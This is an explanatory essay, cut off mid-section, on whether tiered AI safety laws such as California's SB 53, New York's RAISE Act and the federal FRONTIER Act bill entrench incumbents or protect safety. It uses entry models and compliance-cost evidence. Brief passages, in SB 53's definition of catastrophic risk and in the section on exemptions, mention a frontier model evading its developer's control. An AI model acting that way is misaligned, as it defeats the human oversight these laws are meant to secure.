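# Do proportionate AI safety obligations entrench incumbents or protect safety?

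## What AI safety laws ask of large and small developers

A proportionate obligation is a legal duty that varies with a firm's size or the risk of its products. Regulators of banks, medicines and chemicals have used such duties for decades, but they are new in artificial intelligence. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All these laws put the heaviest duties on the companies that train the largest models. A bill before the US Congress would do the same nationwide.

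Proportionate AI safety laws sort firms or products into tiers, with the same duties applying across each tier. A threshold is the level at which a tier begins, such as a given amount of computing power, revenue or spending. The choice of threshold has raised two concerns.

Some fear that safety obligations will weaken competition. Writing a safety plan, testing models against it and hiring an auditor may cost a developer with no users about as much as one with a hundred million, so the expense is hardest on newcomers. If it is high enough, challengers will stay out of the market or sell to a larger rival, giving incumbents (firms already established in the market) a lasting advantage unrelated to the quality of their products. The Trump administration has used a version of this argument against state AI laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026),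 a memorandum from the attorney general, repeats the president's complaint that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Exempting small firms only partly addresses the concern, because a challenger that wants to catch up with the leaders will eventually have to cross the threshold.

The other fear is that a law exempting small developers could exempt a dangerous model. California governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered only very large models costing more than $100 million to train. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote in his veto message, adding that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer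 Protection, reprints the message.

Raising a threshold eases the worry that the obligations entrench incumbents but adds to the worry that they don't protect safety. Both the exact numbers and what they measure therefore matter a good deal.

### Training compute and frontier models

Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

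C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need a little over three months. The 10^26 figure is the total number of operations, although papers from the California legislature sometimes add "per second" to it.

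The first threshold in the American laws is 10^26 training operations. The California Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature on whether the definitions need updating, reproduces the enacted wording. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer, so the law can cover a company before it has a product to sell.

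In October 2025, just after Newsom signed the California law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that by outside estimates "only a few" models exceeded the law's computing threshold. The European Union set its own threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

### The four main duties

The American laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. Under California's SB 53, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also evade the control of its developer or user, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

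A **safety framework** is a document explaining how a developer manages such risks. It covers the capability levels that would count as a warning, the safeguards that then apply, the review before release, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the response to an accident. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law prescribes the topics but no particular standard of safety, so a developer can limit its obligations under the framework by making weak commitments, though the public can read them.

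SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a **transparency report** when it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this requires safety testing. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers that already publish a "system card" or "model card" (the technical description that usually comes with a new model) can include the required information there.

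SB 53 requires **incident reports** from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a small laboratory need not report the theft of its weights on that ground if nobody is hurt.

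In an **independent audit**, an outsider checks the developer's work. Legislators have hesitated over this duty the most, and it may be the hardest of the four for a small firm to absorb, because the firm has to pay someone else to do it. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own framework or judge whether the framework is good enough. The proposed federal law would require both, at different tiers.

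### Who owes what in December 2026

Higher tiers carry the duties of the tiers below them, so the table lists only what each tier adds.

| Law | Status | Where the tier begins | What developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Model above 10^26 operations | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections |
| | | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Safety framework; risk assessments in the transparency report; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
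| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Governor signed December 2025; amendment March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Governor signed 6 July 2026 | Follows the SB 53 model | Similar framework duties, plus an independent audit of safety practices |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, with simpler ways to comply for small firms |
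| | | Model above 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, in House committee | Model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| | | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration and fee |
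| | | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The three state laws are closely related. New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it close to California's text. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates the resulting amendment to March 2026. The two statutes now have "largely identical scope", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences,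 which include the reporting deadline, minor but meaningful.

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). California's SB 53 once contained a yearly audit requirement, which would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed it before the final vote. California has since set standards for outside audits of AI systems instead, through two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports. SB 813 creates a framework for such audits, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors.

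The EU's lower tier is much wider than any in the American laws, since every provider of a general-purpose model must complete some paperwork. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from part of the documentation. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", a risk the act presumes for any model above 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results or the number of business users.

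A recital of the EU AI Act, which guides interpretation, calls for compliance to take account of a provider's size and for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, to have simplified ways to comply without excessive cost. But the Act does not exempt small firms from the upper tier on the basis of revenue. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has the same duties of risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting as a large company, though perhaps with simpler paperwork. In California, the same start-up would have no obligations under SB 53, because its model falls below the 10^26 threshold.

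The FRONTIER Act, which is still only a proposal, is the most finely graded of the five. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's legislation-tracking entry, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its vocabulary from SB 53 but differs from it in ways relevant to both fears.

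For developers in the lowest tier, the federal duty to report incidents is stricter than California's. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. The federal transparency report also has an extra item, a list of the risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, but this would presumably be empty for the lowest tier because those developers need not have a framework.

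In the middle tier, the developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had kept to its framework. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The top tier adds an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Department of Commerce, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months and, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

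Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the company's revenue or spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the maximum penalty for disobeying such an order as $10 million per violation per day. This power partly addresses the concern about exempted systems, but it covers only models above 10^26 operations. It also depends on someone in government knowing that the danger exists, and a company in the lowest tier has no auditor who might notice it first.

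The bill would also bar states from imposing transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is meant to cover. If Congress passes the bill in this form, the federal thresholds would largely replace the state ones.

Meanwhile, the administration has challenged a different kind of state AI law in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, which deals with discrimination by automated systems. It was the only state law the president's executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

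### What compute, revenue and spending stand in for

Legislators want to regulate danger, but nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so they use numbers that are easier to get. The three numbers in these laws describe different things, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating them as interchangeable measures of "size".

**Training compute** is a property of the model and is used as a proxy for its capability. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, which makes planning easier, but outsiders can usually only estimate the figure. Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy as training methods improve, and some capable systems already fall below the threshold. *The California Report on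 Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote at Newsom's request after the SB 1047 veto, recommends against relying on any single metric. It concludes that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny".

**Revenue** is a firm-level measure that stands in for the ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how many people the firm's products reach. Accountants already calculate it, so it is inexpensive to use and fairly hard to dispute. It does not directly measure danger. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the $500 million test in SB 53 as a way to place responsibility on the companies with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. The test does this only as long as the firms that sell the most also train the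 most.

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. In early July 2025, the bill applied to anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 operations, with no financial test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 16 July. Its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), cites the report's doubts about compute and records an agreed amendment under which a developer would also need annual revenue above $100 million to count as a "large developer". The stated aim was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic, a leading AI company, had used the same figure in its own proposal on 7 July.

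By 5 September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the loss of the audit and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments also created the lower tier. Under the July version, a developer with $50 million in revenue had no obligations, even if it had trained one of the largest models in the world, while a developer with $300 million had to meet all of them. Under the September version, which became law, both must provide the short transparency report and the incident reports, but neither needs a safety framework. The amendments therefore reduced the obligations of mid-sized companies and brought the smallest frontier developers into the law for the first time since July.

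The $500 million figure may not be final either. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due on 1 January 2027, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still treats which companies to cover as an open design choice.

**Spending** is also a property of the firm, but it reflects ambition and resources more than commercial success. A laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model years before it earns much. The FRONTIER Act tries to cover such laboratories by counting everything a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to large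 research and development budgets leaves smaller innovators free to build. But money spent on safety evaluations and security counts towards the threshold, so a cautious developer reaches the next tier slightly sooner than a careless one with the same training budget. Private companies also seldom publish their spending, which makes it harder for outsiders to check than revenue.

The tests also cover different periods. SB 53 uses one calendar year, while the FRONTIER Act uses the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. The FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test therefore averages less than $17 million a year, and its $1 billion spending test about $333 million a year.

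The laws can treat the same company very differently, as three hypothetical developers illustrate, each with one model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The first is a young laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI. California classes it as an ordinary frontier developer and requires the short report. Over three years, it earns $60 million and spends $1.2 billion, so the federal bill would place it in the middle tier, which requires a safety framework, a yearly audit and a registration fee.

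The second is an established software group with $2 billion in annual revenue and an AI budget of $200 million a year. California places it in the upper tier. The federal bill would place it in the lowest tier because its three-year AI spending of $600 million is below $1 billion, even though it is far better able to pay than the young laboratory.

The third, a research company that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing, stays in the lowest tier under both. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework or an audit only from developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company with no sales would never need either, however much it spent.

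## How a fixed compliance cost changes the number of firms

A safety duty keeps challengers out only if it costs enough to change their plans, which depends on their other costs of entering the market. A standard model of competition, which dates back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, lets us compare these costs exactly.

### Entry when all firms are alike

Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price falls as their total output, Q, rises:

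P = a − bQ

Here a is the most that any buyer would pay, and b is the fall in price for each extra unit sold. Every unit costs c to make. A firm that makes q units earns (P − c)q before fixed costs. It expands until the margin on one more unit, P − c, only just makes up for the lower price on the units it already sells, which is bq. When all n firms do this, each makes (a − c)/[b(n + 1)] units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

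(a − c)² / [b(n + 1)²]

Let K be the cost of entry, such as the cost of developing a first product, and let F be the fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the firm's output. Firms keep entering until the profit above falls to K + F, so

n + 1 = (a − c) / √[b(K + F)]

The effect on the number of firms depends on the size of F relative to K. The table assumes that (a − c)²/b equals 100K and that the number of firms can be fractional.

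| Fixed compliance cost | Example | Number of firms | Rise in the margin, P − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 | |
| 1% of K | $10 million against $1 billion | 8.95 | 0.5% |
| 20% of K | $400,000 against $2 million | 8.13 | 9.5% |
| Equal to K | $2 million against $2 million | 6.07 | 41% |

Although the $10 million cost is 25 times the $400,000 one, it removes only about a twentieth of a firm, while the smaller cost removes almost a whole firm. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so they look more like the $1 billion example. A company that adapts an existing model for dentists might start with $2 million, but the American frontier laws don't apply to it unless it has trained a frontier model.

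F must include future payments as well as the first payment. An audit that costs $1 million every year has a present value of about $10 million at a discount rate of 10%.

The model describes where a market settles in the long run. An incumbent that has already spent K will stay as long as its operating profit covers F, but a newcomer must expect to cover both K and F. A new rule may therefore delay the next entrant without driving any incumbent out at first. In the example, with no rule, a tenth firm enters once the market (measured by (a − c)²/b) has grown by 21%. If F is 1% of K, it enters at 22% growth. If F is 20% of K, it enters at 45%, and the nine incumbents share the growth until then.

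If the number of firms could be fractional, incumbents would gain nothing in the long run, because the wider margin would exactly cover F. The result changes in real markets, which have a whole number of firms. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a fixed cost that falls equally on every firm if the cost pushes out one competitor. Suppose nine firms just break even in the $1 billion example and a rule then costs each of them $10 million. If firms can avoid all their costs by leaving, one does. The other eight, which only broke even before the rule, now each earn about $1.235 billion before fixed costs, or $225 million after paying both K and F.

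The gain depends on how profitable the firms were beforehand. If the nine firms had been earning 5% more than they needed to break even, none would leave and each would be $10 million poorer. Hviid and Olczak found that such a gain is possible in all Cournot models and in many others, because profit per firm rises at an increasing rate as the number of firms falls. The survivor can even be less efficient than the firm that leaves. By contrast, a rule that raises the cost of each unit usually hurts a firm whose own costs rise as much as its rivals' do.

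### When a rule costs rivals more

Firms differ, and an incumbent has more to gain from a rule that costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market in which one dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small competitors accepts it. If a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the fringe to produce, the fringe sells less and leaves more customers to the dominant firm. The dominant firm profits if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

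For example, suppose a dominant firm has half the market, and a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.5% and raises the fringe's supply by 1%. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, a rule that adds $2 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by $1. The dominant firm then gains if the rule adds less than $1 to its own average cost.

With this strategy, the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it sold below cost to ruin a competitor, and it can profit even if no rival closes. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out "while being virtually costless to the predator". But *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) showed that prices can fall in some cases, and that total welfare can rise if production moves from high-cost rivals to a lower-cost producer.

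A safety framework affects competition through firms' decisions to enter the market. It doesn't make each extra unit more expensive, so it would not by itself lead existing small rivals to sell less. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) noted in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that a potential entrant considers its average cost when deciding whether to enter, and that a fixed cost raises this average most for a firm that expects modest sales.

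The same paper notes that a rule can benefit consumers and also raise some producers' profits, so an incumbent's gain doesn't prove that the rule is unnecessary. Salop and colleagues proposed a test for whether profit-seeking by incumbents could explain a rule. If the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, profit-seeking can't explain it. If it could, profit-seeking may or may not be the explanation.

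California's SB 53 partly passes this test, because its most expensive duties apply to the leading companies and not to their smallest rivals. A challenger just above the $500 million revenue threshold is in a weaker position because it needs much the same documents as a company with fifty times its sales.

### Markets that stay concentrated without any rule

Few companies train frontier models, but that alone is not evidence that regulation has kept others out. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) offers another explanation. Some entry costs are exogenous because technology sets them, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous because firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research to win customers, and they can't recover the money if they fail.

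In the entry model, if the market becomes four times as large and K stays the same, the number of firms rises from 9 to 19. But if the larger market leads firms to spend four times as much on research, K quadruples too and the number of firms stays at nine. Research spending may keep rising as the market grows, so a few large firms can dominate a market of any size.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, later examined a wider set of industries and found support for most of its predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

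Training a frontier model fits the endogenous type fairly well. A developer chooses how much computing power to buy, and buys more because a better model attracts users. As rivals match the spending, K rises and a given compliance cost matters less. If K went from $1 billion to $4 billion, a $10 million compliance cost would reduce the number of firms in the example from 9 to 8.99.

This reply to the entrenchment argument is strong for challengers that copy the leaders' approach. It is weaker for a challenger that has found a much cheaper way to build a competitive model, because its K is small and the same F is a larger share of its budget. A threshold based on training compute will exempt some of the firms whose savings come from using less compute.

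### How a rule can help an unknown firm

This analysis assumes that a rule changes costs but not demand. Salop and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that a rule improves the product and so raises demand. If a safety law makes buyers trust AI products more, a rises and the market can support more firms. In the example, a compliance cost of 20% of K leaves the number of firms unchanged if a − c rises by about 9.5%.

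Newcomers may gain the most from a credible safety rule, because incumbents already have a reputation. Suppose four trusted firms share the market and each earns 4K before fixed costs. A fifth has an equally good product, but customers have never heard of it and would pay less for it, by a tenth of a − c. Under the same Cournot model, the fifth firm would expect to earn only 0.69K before fixed costs, so it stays out. If a credible rule persuaded customers that its product was as safe as the others, it would earn 2.78K and could enter even with a compliance cost as large as K. Each incumbent's profit before fixed costs would then fall from 4K to 2.78K.

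The trust argument requires customers to believe that compliance means something, and they may not if a framework is full of weak promises. They also have to care about the risk in question. The American laws deal with catastrophes whose victims would mostly be other people, and a business buying a customer-service model may pay little extra to prevent them. An exempt small firm also gets no certificate to show its customers unless it complies voluntarily. The trust argument is therefore more convincing for duties that customers can easily check and that cover harms to themselves than for the duties in SB 53.

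### Compliance costs by firm size in the United States

The models assume that compliance costs are fixed, which would imply that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. Two large studies of American regulation as a whole have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much firms spend on staff who do compliance work. They identified 829 tasks that involved regulation among the 19,636 job tasks described in O*NET, a US database of occupations. They used these to estimate how much of each job was compliance, which came to 34% for compliance officers. They then combined the estimates with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

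The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under a narrow definition, and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax. The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes of this pattern. Above 500 employees, firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. The share of compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. Below 500, legal exemptions lower costs for the smallest firms. The researchers also tested whether small firms have lower costs because inspectors ignore them, by separating tasks that respond to new rules from tasks that respond to changes in agencies' enforcement staff. The tasks that respond to new rules accounted for nearly all of the cost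 difference between small and mid-sized firms.

This result is mixed for the entrenchment argument. Start-ups bear the lightest compliance burden, but the burden grows just as a firm becomes large enough to threaten the market leaders. The data also partly support the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since firms operating in several states spent more on compliance than single-state firms of the same size.

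The measure has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only existing firms, not those that never started, and it doesn't separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. It also excludes payments to outside lawyers and consultants. That omission seems small on average, since outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite. But a young laboratory may outsource most of its compliance work, as well as any audit.

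*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used machine learning to extract federal agencies' estimates of expected costs from major regulations issued between 1970 and 2018, and to match them to industries. The regulations mainly covered matters such as pollution and workplace safety. By this measure, the annual cost rose by almost $1 trillion, about 5% of US GDP in 2018. Small firms faced an average of $9,093 per employee, compared with $5,246 for large ones.

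The study then compared small and large establishments in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, the number of small establishments fell by 1.4% and the number of large ones rose by 1.2%. Rules that agencies had proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend in the affected industries caused the results. New firms also responded less to good investment opportunities, which is the closest evidence in either study to a direct measure of entry.

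Singla also found that, since the late 1990s, the concentration associated with regulation has come with lower productivity, less investment and higher prices. If rules were raising concentration by screening out poor producers, it should have come with higher productivity.

The studies conflict most plainly over which firms pay more. Part of the reason is that Singla treats every cost as fixed and divides the cost of a rule equally among the establishments it covers, so a workshop with five employees is assigned the same cost as a plant with two thousand. The higher cost per employee for small firms therefore follows largely from the method and isn't evidence that compliance costs are fixed. Trebbi and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they measured what firms of each size actually spent on staff. The studies also define "small" differently. Much of Singla's analysis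 groups together all firms with fewer than 500 employees, which hides the rise in costs that Trebbi and colleagues found within that group.

The totals are far apart too. The shares that Trebbi and colleagues report come to roughly $600 to $1,500 per employee at the average wage in their data, about $43,700, which is well below Singla's figures for either size of firm. Equipment explains some of the difference, because environmental rules make up the largest part of Singla's total and often require machinery or cleaner materials.

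The two studies are easier to reconcile on what happens after costs rise. Trebbi and colleagues describe Singla's finding that small firms shrink and large firms grow as in line with their own. That finding may also explain an older disagreement that Singla describes, in which Bailey and Thomas (2017) found that regulation reduced employment and Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) found no effect. Losses at small firms and gains at large ones can cancel out in an industry's total.

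Singla estimates that regulation explains 31–37% of the rise in American firms' market power. The calculation multiplies the estimated effect of regulatory costs by their growth over several decades, then compares the result with the actual rise in concentration and markups. Each doubling of costs has a small effect, but the total is large because costs grew so much. This estimate is much less secure than the finding that activity shifted from small establishments to large ones, and it is of little use for predicting the effect of a single new law. AI safety duties also consist mostly of skilled work and outside advice, with little of the machinery that environmental rules require, so the staffing data are probably the better guide to how their costs vary with firm size.

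## How exemptions for small firms change behaviour and risk

Trebbi and colleagues found that the smallest American firms spend a smaller share of their payroll on compliance than mid-sized firms do, partly because of legal exemptions. Exemptions help newcomers, but they also give firms a reason to stay small and may leave dangerous activity unsupervised.

### When a small firm should be exempt

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, argued for lighter rules for small firms. They modelled a regulator that taxes a harmful activity, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. If large firms can comply more cheaply for their size than small ones, a tiered rule can leave some people better off than a uniform rule and nobody worse off, but only under certain conditions. Brock and Evans also suggested improvements to the tiering schemes of their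 day.

The general principle is that a duty is worth imposing on a firm when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose a pollution rule prevents s dollars of harm for each unit a firm makes. The firm makes q units a year, and compliance costs it a fixed F dollars a year. The rule is worth applying if

sq > F

so regulators should exempt any firm that makes fewer than F/s units. If F is $50,000 and the rule prevents $10 of damage per tonne, the break-even point is 5,000 tonnes. Applying the rule to a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes would cost $50,000 to prevent $10,000 of damage. The exemption makes sense only because the cost is fixed. If compliance cost $5 per tonne, the rule would be worth applying to every factory, however small.

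The argument fails when one product can do catastrophic harm whatever the size of its maker. Let H be the loss and Δp the amount by which the duty cuts its annual probability. The duty is now worth imposing if

Δp × H > F

and the firm's output no longer matters. A $1 million duty that guards against a $1 billion loss pays once it cuts the annual chance of that loss by one in a thousand, whether the developer has ten customers or ten million.

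Nobody knows whether a safety framework or an audit reduces the risk by that much, so the formula can't show whether any particular duty is worth its cost. But it does imply that low revenue alone is a poor reason for an exemption.

Many AI risks grow with a developer's number of customers, but to different degrees. More customers mean more chances for someone to misuse a model, so for this risk a small developer is less dangerous than a large one with the same model. The number of customers matters much less when the danger is that thieves will steal the weights or that the model will evade control during testing.

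### Notches and bunching

An exemption has to end somewhere, and firms can see where. Take a hypothetical firm that earns a profit of 20% of its revenue and faces $5 million a year in new costs if its revenue exceeds $500 million. At exactly $500 million it earns $100 million. At $510 million it would earn $102 million before the new costs and $97 million after them. It does better above the threshold only if

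0.2 × revenue − $5 million > $100 million

which means revenue above $525 million. The firm therefore prefers $500 million to anything between $500 million and $525 million. Economists call the jump in costs a notch. If many firms respond by holding back, an unusual number of them will bunch just below the threshold.

How much this matters depends on how fast firms grow. A firm whose revenue doubles every year passes through the $25 million band in about 26 days, so it has little reason to turn away customers to avoid a cost it will soon have to pay anyway. A firm growing by 10% a year takes about six months, and one growing by 3% takes about 20 months. SB 53's threshold also applies to revenue for a whole calendar year, so a company that goes from $400 million one year to $800 million the next never reports a figure in the band.

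The width of the band is the new cost divided by the profit margin. With a margin of 2%, the band would run from $500 million to $750 million, and even a firm that doubles its revenue every year would take seven months to cross it. The calculation doesn't apply to a company that sells at a loss to win users, because it isn't trying to maximise this year's profit.

A recurring cost, such as a yearly audit, gives a firm a much stronger reason to stay small than a one-off cost, such as writing a first safety framework. If the $5 million were a one-off cost, waiting a year would save only the interest on it. At 10%, that is $500,000, and the band would shrink to $2.5 million of revenue.

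### The 50-employee threshold in France

The best-known evidence on bunching comes from French labour law. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, run a profit-sharing plan and send the labour ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

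*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the number of firms of each size to estimate what these duties cost. It drew on tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and focused on some 200,000 manufacturers. In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. In France, it spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. Firms just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. Among firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 the next year, while only 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size.

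Above the threshold, the curve resumes at about 59 employees and stays below the original curve from there on, which suggests that each extra worker adds to the cost of the duties. A fixed cost alone would also produce a spike at 49 and a gap just above it, but the number of larger firms would then return to the original curve. Garicano and colleagues put the burden at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

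For a firm with exactly 50 employees, the estimated cost of complying is only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, or less than €7,000. Costs on this scale could still deter firms from growing, because growing from 49 to 59 employees raised a typical firm's profit by only about €13,500 a year in the accounting data, close to the estimated cost of complying at that size.

The study's most quoted figure is a loss of 3.4% of French GDP, but only part of it comes from firms that stay at 49 employees. Most of it arises because French wages can't fall enough to offset the cost of the duties, so about 140,000 jobs disappear. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of complying, and output would fall by only 0.02%.

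The calculation also includes little benefit from the duties themselves. Garicano and colleagues checked whether wages fall above the threshold, as they might if workers valued works councils enough to accept lower pay, and found no sign that they do. They acknowledged that this check leaves out benefits to other people, such as lower public health costs if safety committees prevent accidents.

In their estimates, the main winners were small firms, which pay lower wages and escape the duties. The main losers were workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms. A threshold like this one protects small, less productive firms and does little to entrench the largest companies. It also holds back more productive firms that would otherwise have grown past 50 employees, some of which might have become serious competitors.

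Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modelled the same French threshold differently, as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees and a payroll tax in each later period. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, also found bunching among American banks.

The French estimates are a poor guide to how much bunching AI laws will cause. A manufacturer that hires one or two people a year can stay at 49 employees for a long time without giving up much, but a fast-growing AI laboratory would have to turn away a large part of its business to stay below $500 million in revenue. If any company bunches below that threshold, it will more likely be an established, slow-growing software company that also develops a frontier model.

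### When staying small reduces harm

Bunching may have a benefit, because a firm that makes less of something harmful may also do less harm. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) works out when this is true. In its model, unlike that of Brock and Evans, the regulator can see how much a firm makes but not how productive it is. Regulation reduces the harm from each unit but does not eliminate it. The most productive firms exceed the threshold and comply, a middle group stops exactly at the threshold, and the least productive firms stay below it, as they would have anyway.

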